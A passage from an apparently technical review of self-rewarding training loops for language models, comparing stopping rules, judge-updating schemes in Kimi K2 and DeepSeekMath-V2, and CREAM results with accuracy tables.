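Stopping adds about 2.3 points and weighting about 1.1, and neither effect depends much on the other. The benefit of stopping confirms that later rounds did harm, but not that a lack of new information caused it. Any rule that stopped at a good time would have helped, just as early stopping limited the damage in Lin's experiments with a correct grader. The size of the benefit also depends on how many extra rounds the other runs had, which isn't given in the ablation.

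A comparison of stopping rules on the six 15-round runs makes this easier to judge. The table gives the average accuracy on MATH of the model each rule would select:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average round selected |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last round | 39.01% | 15.0 |
| Stop when information gain stays low | 46.32% | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out problems stalls | 47.01% | 7.7 |
| Pick the best round in hindsight | 47.15% | 7.7 |

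Using the information gain recovers most of the loss without needing correct answers, which is useful when no labelled problems are available. When they are available, checking held-out accuracy works slightly better, matching the information gain on one run and beating it on the other five. A fixed limit of six or seven rounds would have been a useful comparison, since it needs no measurements.

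In all six runs, the gain fell below its threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, which makes it a useful early warning. The delay also weakens the explanation that a loop needs new text to improve, because accuracy should then have stopped rising when the gain ran out. A model can probably keep getting better at solving familiar kinds of problem for a while.

The signal's warning came at the same round when the proxy was a different small model, and when differences in length and formatting between rounds were removed. But when a run switched from mathematics to programming, a proxy trained on mathematics gave the warning two rounds after the peak. Retraining the proxy on the first round of programming moved the warning to one round before the peak.

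A direct way to test for exhaustion is to supply new material and see whether the loop recovers. After ATRI stopped, Wang and colleagues continued training on questions from public mathematics collections. To choose these questions, they trained one proxy on the model's apparently correct answers and another on its apparently wrong ones, then kept questions that looked new and resembled the failures. This raised the average by another 2.12 points, to 55.67%.

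Only the questions came from outside. The model still wrote the answers and used its own majority vote as the label, so the improvement can't have come from better labels. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the loop had run short of useful problems. However, the researchers describe removing questions that duplicated the loop's own but mention no similar check against the test problems, so some of the gain could come from questions close to those in the benchmarks.

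### Training the judge to keep up

Two 2025 reports on large training runs address the possibility that the judge improves more slowly than the generator. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, this critic also trains on tasks whose results a program can check. This is meant to give the critic a steady supply of correct verdicts, so that its standards don't drift as the generator changes.

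Updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers should prevent drift on those tasks. It would also prevent drift on essays or advice only if enough of the critic's skill carries over, and there is little evidence on whether it does. A critic could get better at finding arithmetic errors and still prefer long answers. The Kimi K2 report describes this design but doesn't compare it with a frozen critic, so we can't tell from the model's good overall performance how much the updates contributed.

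DeepSeekMath-V2 applies the idea to mathematical proofs, where matching a final answer to a key isn't enough. Its first judge learns from proofs that human experts have scored. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so the system spends more computation on judging. It samples many separate reviews of each proof, then checks whether the flaws they report are real. A proof gets a low score if enough reviews find a confirmed flaw and full marks if none does. The system then trains the next judge on these scores.

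Repeated checking can find errors that one reading would usually miss. If a single review has a 20% chance of spotting a subtle gap, 16 independent reviews have a 97% chance of spotting it at least once. More reviews also raise more false alarms, which is why the second check is necessary. Extra reviews add nothing if the judge keeps repeating the same verdict, as the larger models tested by Song and colleagues usually did. The approach therefore depends on training judges whose reviews differ.

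In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. This takes self-judging further than the Kimi K2 design, because nothing outside the loop then corrects the judge. The report presents the method and final results, but it doesn't include a run of the same generator with a frozen judge, which would isolate the effect of updating the judge.

*J-Zero* compares an updated judge with a frozen one on a much smaller scale, and its generator kept improving for longer with the updated judge. Meta-rewarding, the other remedy of this kind with a control run, gained most of its advantage after judge training had ended. The case for updating judges therefore rests mainly on one controlled experiment with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The largest systems that use the method provide little evidence about why they work.

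### How much each remedy takes from outside

The remedies differ in what they add once the loop is running:

| Remedy | Information from outside | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM | None | Yes, over five rounds |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | None | Yes, over four rounds for the older rejected answers |
| ATRI weighting and stopping | None about correctness | Yes |
| ATRI with public questions | New questions, no answers | Partly, since it also adds training |
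| *J-Zero* judge updates | None | Yes, over ten rounds |
| Kimi K2 critic updates | Results of checkable tasks | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 judge updates | Expert scores, until the last two rounds | No |

A closed loop creates no new information about the task, so remedies that add nothing from outside can only help a model use the information it already has or lose it more slowly.

How far that goes depends on the model. The CREAM experiments included a loop in which an outside reward model, corrected with the answers to the training questions, ranked the model's outputs. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests:

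| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2, outside labels | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama 3, self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama 3, outside labels | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

For Llama 2, CREAM prevented the collapse but produced only about a tenth of the improvement that outside labels did. The generator produced plenty of better answers that the self-judge couldn't identify. For Llama 3, CREAM did as well as the outside labels, so the model seems to have already had most of the necessary information.

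A smaller test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They kept CREAM's loss but took the second judgement from the outside judge instead of the earlier model. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average from 48.83% to 50.16%. Llama 3's average went from 81.72% to 81.58%, so the stronger model gained nothing from replacing its predecessor's judgement with an independent one.
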